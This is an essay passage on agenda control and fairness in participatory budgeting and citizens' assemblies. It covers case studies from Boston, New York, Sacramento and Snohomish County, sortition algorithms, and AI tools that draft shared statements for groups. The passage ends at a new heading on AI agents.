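Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda-setting on a flying club they belonged to, which had to decide by majority vote at a single meeting which aircraft to buy. Members held strong and conflicting opinions, and a few hundred possible fleets were still under discussion. Plott and Levine explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that they had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

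Levine and Plott controlled the questions and their order, but not the votes. Each question divided the remaining fleets into groups and asked the members which group to keep. Levine and Plott expected people who didn't know how others would vote to follow simple rules, such as keeping the group with their favourite fleet or avoiding the one with their least favourite. They used this to design a series of questions that should lead to the fleet they themselves wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

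One meeting is weak evidence, since the club might have chosen the same fleet under a different agenda. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory committees in which each participant's earnings depended on what the group chose, so the researchers knew what everyone wanted. When they changed the agenda but kept the preferences the same, the group's choice generally changed too. They wrote only that this kind of control seems possible "within a range of circumstances". The club's members also had no chance to reopen the question at a second meeting.

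### Leaving a project off

Keeping an option off the ballot takes far less skill than any of this. Suppose an official strikes the river restoration from the region's list. The 25 people who approve only that project now get nothing under any aggregation rule, because no rule can fund a project that isn't on the list. This includes a proportional rule, even though their share of the budget, at a million each, would have exactly paid for the restoration.

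The official doesn't need to know anyone else's preferences. The damage is hard to see afterwards because the 25 either stay at home or hand in blank ballots, and the published result looks the same as if they had never cared about the river.

Some projects have to be left off the list. Before a vote, most organisers check proposals for cost, legality and feasibility, a step known as vetting. Without it, people would waste votes on proposals such as a bridge that the region has no right to build. But a proposal's feasibility depends on how hard somebody tries to make it work.

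### Boston's list

Much of the work in Boston's current participatory budgeting cycle comes before the vote. According to the City of Boston's *Ideas in Action*, between July 1 and August 7, 2026, residents submitted more than 1,300 ideas for spending $2 million. In October, more than 150 people prioritized a short list of ideas at forums in three parts of the city. The City of Boston's *Proposal Development* lists the 12 draft proposals that 96 residents and 12 city departments developed from the results on November 5. Residents will vote in January 2027.

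Someone reduced 1,300 ideas to a short list before the forums met. The city's Office of Participatory Budgeting runs the process with guidance from an oversight board, under a rulebook with eligibility criteria. In its public summary of the cycle, the office does not explain who drew up the short list, how long it was or why the other ideas were excluded. Residents at the forums narrowed the list further, and those at the November meeting settled the content of the proposals with the departments that would have to carry them out.

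Twelve out of 1,300 is less than one in a hundred, but this overstates how many ideas were lost, because people who draft proposals combine similar ones. Combining ideas also limits residents' choices. One draft offers new and expectant parents meal deliveries, behavioural health support, wellness sessions and paid work, so a resident who wants to fund the meals has to fund the rest as well.

The city invited comments on the drafts until November 24 and asked what people would add or remove. The comments could improve the 12 remaining drafts, but there was no obvious way to bring back an idea that had been dropped before October.

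Few people help draw up the list. In Boston's first cycle, about 100 residents worked with 20 departments on 15 proposals, 14 of which reached the ballot, and 4,462 people voted, or about 45 for every resident who helped draft. Data+Soul Research's *Ideas in Action Evaluation of the FY26 Cycle* (2026) describes how the city split the drafting stage into two forums for the second cycle. The Beacon Hill Times' *Winning Proposals of the Participatory Budgeting Initiative Announced* (2026) reports eight winning proposals and 4,841 votes in that cycle, only slightly more votes than in the first.

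The city also limits which projects people can propose when it sets the budget. A budget of $2 million rules out a flood wall, however fair the forums are. After the first vote, campaigners quoted in the Center for Economic Democracy's *The Votes Are In* asked for at least $40 million and complained of "band-aid solutions" to problems the city should already be fixing.

### Closed meetings and unanswered calls in New York

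In New York's process, volunteers called budget delegates turn ideas into proposals. Gotham Gazette's *Communities Test Out Participatory Budgeting* reports that in the first cycle, delegates in one Brooklyn district spent about four months reducing roughly a thousand ideas to twenty.

The delegates depended on city agencies, which could block an idea by declining to take responsibility for it. Near one subway entrance, residents wanted to fix a dip in the pavement that flooded whenever it rained. The transit authority said its responsibility ended a few feet from the station, and the transportation department didn't want to rebuild the drain and walkway. The parks department agreed to plant some trees on the hill the water ran down. In another district, a council member's spokesman said some agencies never called back. Council member Brad Lander was more positive, saying most agency staff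 had been keen to take part.

Outsiders have had trouble checking how delegates choose. Williams and Waisanen (2020), in *Real Money, Real Power?*, sent research assistants to observe the process as members of the public. Each had attended one training session for delegates when a council office told the lead researcher that delegate meetings were closed to the public. The team had to pause its work and revise its ethics application. Volunteers might speak more freely without an audience, which may be a decent reason to close such meetings. But the meetings shaped the ballot, and residents whose ideas were dropped in them couldn't find out why.

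*Real Money, Real Power?* is scathing about the whole process, describing limited ideas, rushed meetings and a system "gamed by the usual suspects". The researchers deliberately worked without the organisers' cooperation, so they saw what a resident would see but probably missed some of what happened out of residents' sight. Other research supports part of the complaint. *Managed Participation*, a study of how New York residents and agency staff dealt with each other, concluded that the process had given more people a stake in the budget, but that the way agencies handled local and technical knowledge pushed deliberation aside. Smart Cities Dive reported the same concern from the scholar Celina Su, who said people felt officials and lobbyists had shut down their ideas in favour of "technically feasible" ones.

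New York's council members choose whether to take part in participatory budgeting, and they provide the money. *Does Participatory Budgeting Alter Public Spending?* notes that the typical limit of $1 million per district probably keeps projects small, and that no money moves between districts. A poor district therefore can't use the process to get a share of a rich district's money.

### Rules made before anyone has read the ideas

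Sacramento ran a $1 million pilot in 2022, split equally between two areas, and gave its delegates unusual control by letting them decide how many proposals would reach each ballot and how much a project could cost. According to Third Plateau's *City of Sacramento Participatory Budgeting Evaluation Report* (2023), they had to make these decisions before looking at the ideas. The northern delegates set a maximum of $250,000 per project and the southern delegates $100,000. City staff later estimated that a typical community garden in an existing park would cost at least $300,000, so the delegates had ruled out such a garden in both areas, apparently without meaning to.

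Residents had submitted about 550 ideas. City staff reviewed them for feasibility, and the delegates scored them for need, impact and equity. Ideas with detailed write-ups tended to score higher, which may have favoured people who write well. Delegates also gave higher scores to ideas on subjects or neighbourhoods they knew, because they could supply the missing details. The delegates asked for rough costs, but the staff thought it neither feasible nor appropriate to give accurate estimates for hundreds of ideas that lacked a site or a design.

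Of the 42 people who started as delegates, 22 were left at the last meeting. The facilitators worried that many represented community organisations and had come to secure funding for them. This is a common problem with volunteers, since the people most willing to spend months on a list often have something to gain from it.

### Who frames an assembly's question

A citizens' assembly usually starts with a question instead of a list of projects, and the wording of the question can settle much in advance. The British parliamentary committees that set up a climate assembly in 2020 asked its 108 members how the country should reach net-zero emissions by 2050, not whether it should. The French climate convention likewise began with a target from the government.

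If the region asked an assembly how to protect riverside homes from flooding, the members would probably discuss flood walls. If it asked what the river should be like in thirty years, they would hear much more about restoration. They would not consider the language archive in either case.

The organisers then choose the speakers and write or commission the briefing papers, often with advice from a panel of academics and interest groups. They can treat both sides fairly and still shape the result by deciding what the sides are. For example, if one engineer argues for a high wall and another for a low wall, members hear no case against building a wall at all. Letting members call their own witnesses helps, but only if they know enough to notice who is missing.

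In 2019 the parliament of East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking region, created a permanent citizens' council. Its 24 members come from earlier citizens' assemblies and serve for 18 months. The council chooses the subjects for new assemblies, decides their size and length, and follows up on their recommendations. Parties, the government, council members and any group of residents with 100 signatures can suggest subjects. The parliament doesn't have to adopt an assembly's recommendations, but it has to debate them and give reasons for any it rejects.

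A government in East Belgium therefore can't keep an awkward subject away from an assembly by not asking about it. Some people still control the agenda, but they change regularly and have no election to win. They depend on a permanent secretariat attached to the parliament, whose staff have more experience of the process than any member can gain in 18 months. The small population also makes the signature requirement easier to meet. In a community of just under 80,000, 100 signatures is about one resident in 800. At the same ratio, a region of eight million would require 10,000, which in practice means an organised campaign.

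### AI as drafter and filter

AI would remove some of these difficulties. Agents could estimate the cost of several versions of each of Sacramento's 550 ideas, with different sites and designs. They could also help a resident with a good idea but poor English submit a proposal as thorough as a professional's, which would reduce the advantage that skilled writers had with the delegates.

It would also produce many more proposals. If a full write-up takes a minute, a region that used to get 1,300 ideas might get 50,000. If 34 delegates divided these among themselves and spent two minutes on each, every delegate would have to read for 49 hours, and each proposal would have only one reader. The region would almost certainly use AI to filter the proposals too, and whoever wrote the filter's instructions would take over much of the delegates' power.

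Even an honest error in a cost estimate can change which projects are built. Under the greedy rule, which funds projects in order of votes as long as each still fits the budget, the region's three most popular projects use up the 100 million exactly. If an agent estimates the flood defences at 45 million instead of 40 million, the three no longer fit. The rule then drops one of them and funds the river restoration, which has 25 votes. An error of one eighth is not unusual for a large construction project, and a proposer could also slightly misstate a cost on purpose.

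Merging projects is just as powerful. An agent might notice that the flood defences and the river restoration involve the same stretch of bank and combine them into one project for 65 million. If all 85 supporters approve it, it comes first, and the remaining 35 million pays for the drug programme or the tutoring service but not both. The merger may look like tidying up, but it gets the river restoration funded and leaves the sixty with one project fewer.

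Ranking requires a view of what counts as a good project. A filter that scores proposals by the number of people helped per million spent will put the archive near the bottom before anybody has voted. Researchers who use language models to grade text have also found that the models tend to give longer answers higher scores, which would bring back Sacramento's problem in a new form. When 34 delegates misjudge proposals in different ways, some of their errors cancel out, but a single model repeats the same error across all 50,000 proposals.

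AI could also weaken some of the practical limits on agenda control that Feld and colleagues described. An official who wants to steer a series of votes has to know what people want and find an order of votes that leads to the official's preferred result. An AI system given every resident's comments could estimate their preferences and search for that order. Committees that vote in stages would be more vulnerable to this kind of steering than a region that votes on everything at once.

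Human filtering has problems too. Delegates work in a hurry, agencies fail to return calls, and nobody can rerun a closed meeting to see whether a different group would have kept the drain repair. The region could rerun an AI filter a hundred times with different weights on cost, reach and fairness, and see which proposals survive only under one particular setting. A sensible division would let AI draft proposals, estimate their costs and group them, but allow it to remove one only for failing a published rule, such as lying outside the region's legal powers. People should make the other cuts after seeing the results of the reruns.

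### Safeguards and what they cost

*Participatory Budgeting for Portland* (City Club of Portland, 2025), which looked at more than a dozen American cities, found that participatory budgeting gives residents power over spending but is expensive to administer, and that cities adopt it more for its promise than for proven benefits. Any safeguard added to the process therefore has to be worth the additional cost.

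The most basic measure is to publish the reasons for rejection. At 15 minutes each, explaining 1,300 decisions would take 325 hours, about eight weeks of one person's time. AI could write the explanations at almost no cost, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for any decision, including one made on other grounds. The region should therefore record the rule, the relevant figure and the name of the responsible official when it makes the decision, and use AI only to rewrite that record in plain language.

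Giving proposers reasons for a rejection is of little use unless they can challenge them. A small panel drawn by lot could hear appeals, as long as it finishes before the region prints the ballot. If one in ten of the rejected proposers appealed and each case took an hour, the panel would sit for more than three weeks. Appeals also favour people with time and confidence. For *Why Let the People Decide?*, Hagelskamp, Schleifer and colleagues (2016) interviewed 43 elected officials in the United States, and several who had tried participatory budgeting said it was hard to keep the most advantaged groups from dominating. The panel could reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of rejections that nobody has appealed.

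Several independent cost estimates would guard against both error and bias. If three teams put the flood defences at 38, 40 and 47 million, the region can use the middle figure, so that no single team can get the project rejected by overstating its cost. Three runs of the same model aren't independent, because they will probably share the same mistaken assumption about the price of land. Independent estimates cost money, so the region should buy them mainly where a plausible error would change the result, as it would for the flood defences.

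The last safeguard is for whoever draws up the list to give up control over some of its places. A lottery among eligible proposals is inexpensive to run and hard to rig, but it gives little protection to any particular project. With four places for 300 leftover proposals, each has about a 1.3% chance of being listed. A preliminary public vote can make the list worse. If the region listed only the three projects with the most support, the sixty would fill every place, and the river and the archive would not reach the main vote.

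A petition works better. Suppose each of the 100 voters may sign for one project, and any eligible project with ten signatures goes on the ballot. The ballot then has at most ten projects, and the 25 river supporters and the 15 archive supporters can each get their project on it without anyone's permission. Petitions favour groups that are already organised, though, and scattered people who want the same thing may never find one another. AI could help by telling voters when others have made similar suggestions and letting them decide whether to work together.

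## Selecting participants and helping them reach a view

Once the region has its list of projects, it can let everyone vote straight away, or it can draw a small group by lot and give the members several weekends to study the projects. Everyone can take part in an open vote, but it attracts mostly people who already care. A lottery can produce a group that resembles the population, but the group is small, and by the end its members know things that other residents don't.

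### Who turns up, and at what cost

Mackey Guenther used to collect residents' views on planning for the city of Edmonds, Washington. In KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), he says that such consultations often attract too many older, retired homeowners and too few young working families. A participatory budgeting ballot takes less effort, since people can fill it in within minutes, but Boston's last completed cycle drew 4,841 votes, fewer than one for every hundred residents.

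With open participation, each extra ballot costs next to nothing, and AI is reducing the time it takes to read written comments. Local leaders in Bowling Green, Kentucky, estimated that an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit had saved the county 28 working days on one consultation, according to Gizmodo.

Assemblies cost far more per person because the organisers pay for rooms, facilitators, travel and usually the members' time. The British climate assembly cost about £520,000, or £4,800 for each of its 108 members. The region could easily afford that out of its 100 million, but it would take about a third of Boston's $2 million.

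Time also limits the size of an assembly. Members of the Snohomish County, Washington, assembly worked for about 40 hours. If all of Boston's voters had shared those hours in one room, each could have spoken for 30 seconds.

### From invitation to lottery

In Snohomish County, the nonprofit Civic Genius mailed invitations to 15,000 randomly chosen addresses. Civic Genius also hand-delivered about 250 to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*.

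The people who accept enter the second lottery, in which a computer draws a panel at random within quotas. These quotas are usually ranges. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel that must contain between 19 and 21 women.

Suppose a much larger region, where 30% of people are graduates, is setting up an assembly of 100 people. It invites 10,000 people at random, and 400 volunteer, 60% of them graduates.

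| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Volunteers | 240 | 160 |
| Seats under the quota | 30 | 70 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 12.5% | about 44% |
| An invited person's chance of a seat | 1% | 1% |

A plain lottery among the volunteers would give everyone a 25% chance, but graduates would take about 60 of the 100 seats. The quota reduces this to 30 by giving a non-graduate volunteer three and a half times a graduate's chance. Graduates were three and a half times as likely to volunteer, so the two effects cancel out and each group gets one seat for every hundred people invited, even though the quota looks unfair to the graduates who volunteered.

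### What the selection algorithm equalises

If the only quota were for graduates, the organisers could hold one draw for graduates and another for everyone else. Real assemblies often have quotas for four to eight characteristics, and each member counts towards all of them. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used to rely on software that picked members one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it did nothing to keep the volunteers' chances of selection similar. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Their average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest had at most 0.03%.

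Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, Leximin, raises the lowest chance of selection among volunteers as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It builds a collection of panels that satisfy the quotas and calculates the probability of drawing each one, adding panels until no other would make volunteers' chances more equal. It then draws one panel using those probabilities. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Across ten assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what a plain lottery would have given.

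Giving everyone an equal chance of selection does not determine who serves together. Suppose four volunteers with identical characteristics compete for two seats. An algorithm could toss a coin to select either A and B or C and D. Everyone then has a 50% chance, but A and C can never serve together. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), leximin and related algorithms draw from only a few panels, which can produce extreme cases of this. The paper's alternative makes every panel that satisfies the quotas equally likely, so it would choose among all six possible pairs. This is equivalent to drawing names at random and starting again whenever the result breaks a quota, but the actual algorithm is much faster. It could handle 78 of 86 real selection problems.

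The new method gives volunteers less equal chances of selection than Leximin does, unless the organisers use a slower version that aims for chances set in advance. But it does better on characteristics the organisers have overlooked. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, their panels were more likely than Leximin's to have the right mix anyway. It may also matter that Leximin raises low chances without limiting high ones, which *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) identifies as the reason it is so vulnerable to manipulation.

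### What no lottery can repair

An algorithm can only choose among people who volunteered. In the example, only 160 of the 7,000 non-graduates did. They probably have more spare time, more interest in politics and more trust in government than the other non-graduates, and giving 70 of them seats doesn't correct for those differences. A quota for interest in politics would help somewhat, if volunteers reported their interest honestly.

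Quotas also miss combinations of characteristics. An assembly with 50 women and 50 people under 45 could consist of 50 older women and 50 younger men, with no young women. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) uses young women as its example of a group such quotas fail to protect.

Some members drop out after the lottery. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined records from 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out at higher rates, so the final panel can be less representative than the one selected. Organisers often choose alternates to replace dropouts. Assos and colleagues used past dropout rates to pick the alternates most likely to fill the gaps, which kept panels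 closer to their quotas with fewer alternates than the usual methods need.

The Snohomish County assembly lost more than a quarter of its members. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the organisers selected 40 people. Only 32 came on the first day, and 29 finished. In a group this small, chance can easily affect the result. If 60% of a population supports a proposal, a plain random sample of 29 will fail to show a majority for it about one time in seven, compared with about three times in a hundred for a sample of 100.

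### Three weekends in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to ask an assembly for advice on the county's own use of AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The organisers asked how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. The question assumed that the county should use AI, which some members doubted. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours' work, less than the state's minimum wage, and the organisers provided childcare.

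During the first weekend, the members heard from and questioned academics, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town. They then went through a list of AI tools the county already used, working in small groups. Several members were surprised to learn that one tool helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers.

The assembly's members wrote rules for county staff without hearing from them, because the county executive had kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence. The speakers included the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in government purchasing. The company also sponsored Barrett and Greene's article, which describes the assembly favorably.

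On the second weekend, the members acted out scenes, including a 911 call about a heart attack in which an AI operator failed to recognize how serious it was. They also wrote proposals, posted them on the walls and added notes to one another's. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was a better limit. The facilitators kept changing the groups, and sometimes had members write down a thought and discuss it with one other person before raising it at the table, which helps people who would never speak first in a room of thirty.

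On the last weekend, the members edited the proposals and voted on them anonymously. A proposal needed 80% support to pass. The assembly approved 35 of the more than 50 proposals, according to *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026).

A threshold that high favours proposals that nobody minds. The one proposal that passed unanimously was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Another, that the county should consider the effect on its budget, had over 95% support. But the members also passed some more substantial rules. Under these, the county should tell residents when it has used AI to answer their emails, and an employee should check by hand any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident. An oversight board of experts, residents and county employees should also classify AI systems by risk and arrange audits.

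A proposal that AI shouldn't replace an entire department or class of job failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour, and one more vote would have carried it. Eleven of the people selected had dropped out by then, and their absence may well have decided the most contested question about jobs.

The final report also listed proposals with between 50% and 80% support. Some members complained that facilitators kept steering them away from environmental issues. They then wrote environmental proposals in their own time, which the organisers agreed to print as an appendix. According to the City of Boulder, Colorado, an assembly there published a minority report on one issue in 2025 alongside its 15 majority recommendations. A minority report is more useful to a council than a percentage because it gives the losing side's reasons.

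Members presented their report to the Snohomish council on July 8, 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Richmond (2026) reported that month, in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, that the council had formally recognised their work. There is no public sign so far that the council has turned any of the 35 recommendations into law. The Herald had expected the council to say which proposals it would and would not carry out, and why. Jared Mead, a council member who backed the assembly, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt all the recommendations, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away.

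### How much opinions change

Several Snohomish members said the assembly had changed their minds. A software engineer who had come to help the county get the most out of AI began to think more about its social effects. A self-described Luddite who had hoped to stop the county using AI came to see its value for translation. These are only anecdotes, and both people might have changed their views anyway after five weeks of reading the news.

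Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, provide better evidence. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. In the best versions, a control group answers the same surveys without attending, which helps researchers distinguish the effects of deliberation from those of outside events, such as news that changes everyone's opinions.

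In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together over a long weekend for *America in One Room* and surveyed a control group of 844. Among Republicans who attended, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. The control group showed no comparable change.

Researchers used the same design to study AI in public services. Stanford CDDRL, a centre for research on democracy, summarises a poll about using AI to decide where to settle refugees, whom to place in a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. Overall, participants were more supportive of using AI in such decisions after learning about these uses.

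A control group shows that the event changed people's opinions, but not which part of it did. The briefing papers may have caused most of the change, and the discussions very little. A rise in support also doesn't show that the participants were right. If the briefing on the region's flood defences explains how they work but leaves out how often such projects run over budget, participants will learn more about flood defences but support them more than they should.

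### Lessons from OpenAI's grants

Assemblies meet in person, which is slow and expensive. In 2023 OpenAI looked for alternatives by giving ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. It chose the teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, and most used AI in their processes. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the teams learned.

Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists viewed AI models' behavior more favorably in general. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. One team worked in the Philippines, where speech recognition software had trouble transcribing several major languages. A region that consulted residents only through an app would run into similar problems and would probably overestimate their enthusiasm for AI tutors.

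Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concludes that a process should be thorough enough to reach people's more fundamental values, and sensitive or frequent enough to catch real changes. OpenAI doesn't say how large the shifts were, and some of them may be noise. In a poll of 100 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so two polls on consecutive days can differ even if nobody has changed their mind. People who have never thought about a question may also answer it differently each time. This would be a reason to let them study the projects before voting, since a flood wall takes years to build and the region can't redesign it every time opinion shifts.

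The Collective Dialogues team looked for rules that people on opposing sides would support. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and they strongly disagreed with the majority's choice.

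### Whether the informed few still represent everyone else

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that assemblies undermine their own claim to speak for the public, which rests on their resemblance to it. Members study and debate until many of them change their minds, as the process intends. By the end, the group may still match the population in age and education, but not in opinion. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont concludes that letting such a group decide would require everyone else to defer to it blindly.

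Suppose the invented region draws 20 of its 100 voters by lot, in proportion to the three groups. Twelve support the flood defences, the drug programme and the tutoring, five support the river restoration, and three support the archive. The participants learn that a wall would push water into the town downstream, and seven of the twelve decide the region should restore the river first, which gives the restoration 12 of the 20 votes. The 48 supporters of the flood defences who were not drawn then see a group chosen to resemble the voters recommend a project that none of the 48 approved.

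Fishkin answers that the assembly shows what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn and talk. This is a good reason to listen to the assembly, but it assumes that a second one would reach a similar view. The organisers in Snohomish County were encouraged that different small groups came up with similar ideas, but those groups had heard the same speakers. A region could test the assumption properly by running two assemblies with different speakers and briefing papers, at twice the cost.

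Others reply that voters already defer to politicians, who resemble them much less than an assembly does. That is true, but voters can remove a politician at the next election, and they have no such power over the 20 members of an assembly that has disbanded. Lafont adds that assemblies rarely agree unanimously. If the members split 12 to 8, someone who didn't take part can't tell which side she would have joined, so she has no particular reason to defer to the majority.

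Lafont's objection is much weaker when the assembly only advises. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that nearly all assemblies have been used to inform policymaking, although some theorists would let them replace legislatures and others want them to give the public trustworthy information. Lafont herself favours assemblies that start public debate rather than settle it.

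Oregon tried the informational version in 2010. A panel of 24 randomly selected voters spent several days studying a ballot measure on longer minimum prison sentences, and the state printed their findings in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. The panel opposed the measure 21 to 3, but it passed with 57% of the vote. In a survey experiment by the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure, so the gap was probably partly because few voters had read it.

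The region could do the same by printing a page from its 20 members on the back of the ballot, giving the reasons of both the twelve and the eight. The 48 supporters of the flood defences who stayed at home would then learn about the town downstream before voting, and could still vote for the defences.

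## Using AI to represent people and draft shared positions

The 20 assembly members could write the page that the region prints on the back of its ballot, but the fluent writers among them would probably do most of the writing, and the other 80 voters would have no part in it. A language model can read all 100 people's views and produce a draft within seconds. Researchers have also built systems that do more than draft. Some choose several statements that together reflect a whole population. Others provide AI representatives, which are agents that each speak or vote for one person in a discussion that person doesn't attend.

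### Drafting one statement for a group

The best-known drafting system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested on people in Britain in 2023. Its namesake, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argued that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, modelled the system on a mediator who sees each side in private, so the participants never talked to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

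1. Around five people each wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model turned the paragraphs into many candidate statements.
3. A second model used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule and showed the group the statements that did best.
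5. The participants ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats each of the others wins. Near-copies of a candidate don't split its vote, which is useful when several of a model's 32 drafts are almost identical. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the statements' popularity.

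To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the AI statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over these amateur mediators. Outside raters found the AI statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

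The participants' own opinions also moved closer together. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the shares on each side of a question growing by about eight percentage points on average. The gap didn't grow among 372 people who only read one another's opinions. But people converged similarly when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

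On average, the statements gave the minority view at least proportional weight, although a system built to maximise approval might be expected to write for the majority. The minority view was held by an average of 29% of a group. When the researchers measured how far each statement leaned, that view had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% after the criticisms. People still shifted towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

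Most of the study's 5,734 participants came from an online platform for paid tasks, and only 200 were chosen to match the population of the United Kingdom, though descriptions of the study sometimes call all of them representative. Those 200 met online for three one-hour sessions, without hearing from experts, and discussed nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The study used Chinchilla throughout, a language model that was already dated when the paper appeared, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current model would write.

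### From five people to thousands

Drafting a shared position is much easier for five people than for a city. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The models tended to leave out minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the summaries.

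Zhu and colleagues also had 4,500 other people rate summaries, then asked language models to rate the same ones. The correlation between the two sets of ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement. The region therefore shouldn't rely on one off-the-shelf model to check another's summary. The comparison of the 18 models has a milder form of this problem, because the researchers scored it with a model they had trained on human ratings, and that model's ratings still had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's.

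Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that statements for large groups might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included any the model had made up. They suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, then combine the ten results. Residents could check at each level whether the statement still included their table's view.

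Combining statements in stages could also gradually erase a minority's view. If the region seated its 100 voters at random around ten tables, each table would have one or two archive supporters on average. The archive might get half a sentence in most table statements and disappear from the final one.

A shared statement can also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection from Volpe, a critic of the Habermas Machine, who points out that Habermas didn't argue for steering deliberation towards consensus. In the region's assembly, 12 members want to restore the river first and eight don't. All 20 would probably endorse a statement that the river matters and homes need protection, but it wouldn't help anyone decide how to vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse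 it as a fair account of the debate without sharing every view in it. But several statements will usually describe a disagreement better than one.

### Choosing statements in proportion

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a way to write a short list of statements, which may contradict one another, so that each stands for an equal share of the population. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement stands for *n*/*k* people. The procedure repeats two steps until it has *k* statements:

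1. Among the people who don't yet have a statement, a model looks for one that *n*/*k* of them would rate as highly as possible. Specifically, it maximises the lowest rating within that group.
2. The procedure assigns the statement to the *n*/*k* people who would rate it highest, and sets them aside.

If the model works perfectly, the list has a property called balanced justified representation. Suppose that a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some statement 5 or better. Then at least one of them will get a statement that they rate 5 or better. When the procedure sets aside the first member of the group, everyone in the group is still available, so it could choose their statement. It must therefore choose one that does at least as well, which means that the first member rates it 5 or better.

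In the invented region, each of the five statements represents 20 people. Suppose that voters in the same group all prefer the same statement. The group of 60 then gets three statements, and 20 of the 25 river supporters get one. The other five river supporters have to share the last statement with the 15 archive supporters, who are too few to have their own.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) deals with this by limiting the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If the region allows 100 words, each voter is worth one word, and the archive supporters can have their own 15-word statement. The sixty get 60 words and the river supporters get 25, so readers can see roughly how common each view is from the space it takes up.

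Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. They surveyed 100 Americans, produced five statements and showed them to a new sample of 100. They then matched each statement to 20 people. Of the 100, 84 thought the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is impressive for a subject that divides Americans so sharply.

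The guarantee is less secure than the pilot, because it depends on how well a model predicts what people would think of a statement they haven't seen. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Given two ratings that differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Boehmer and colleagues proved that such errors add up. If the predictions can be wrong by β points, and the statements the model writes can fall δ points short of the best possible, a group may end up with statements

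2β + δ

points worse than the guarantee promises. With one point for each, the shortfall could be three points, which on the scale in the abortion survey is the difference between "exceptionally" and "well".

Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On the suggestions, it averaged 3.54 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.06 for giving GPT-4o all the comments and asking for a proportional list. But GPT-4o, given different instructions, assigned the scores rather than the residents. Models matched human ratings poorly in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so the abortion pilot is much better evidence.

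### Sending an agent instead

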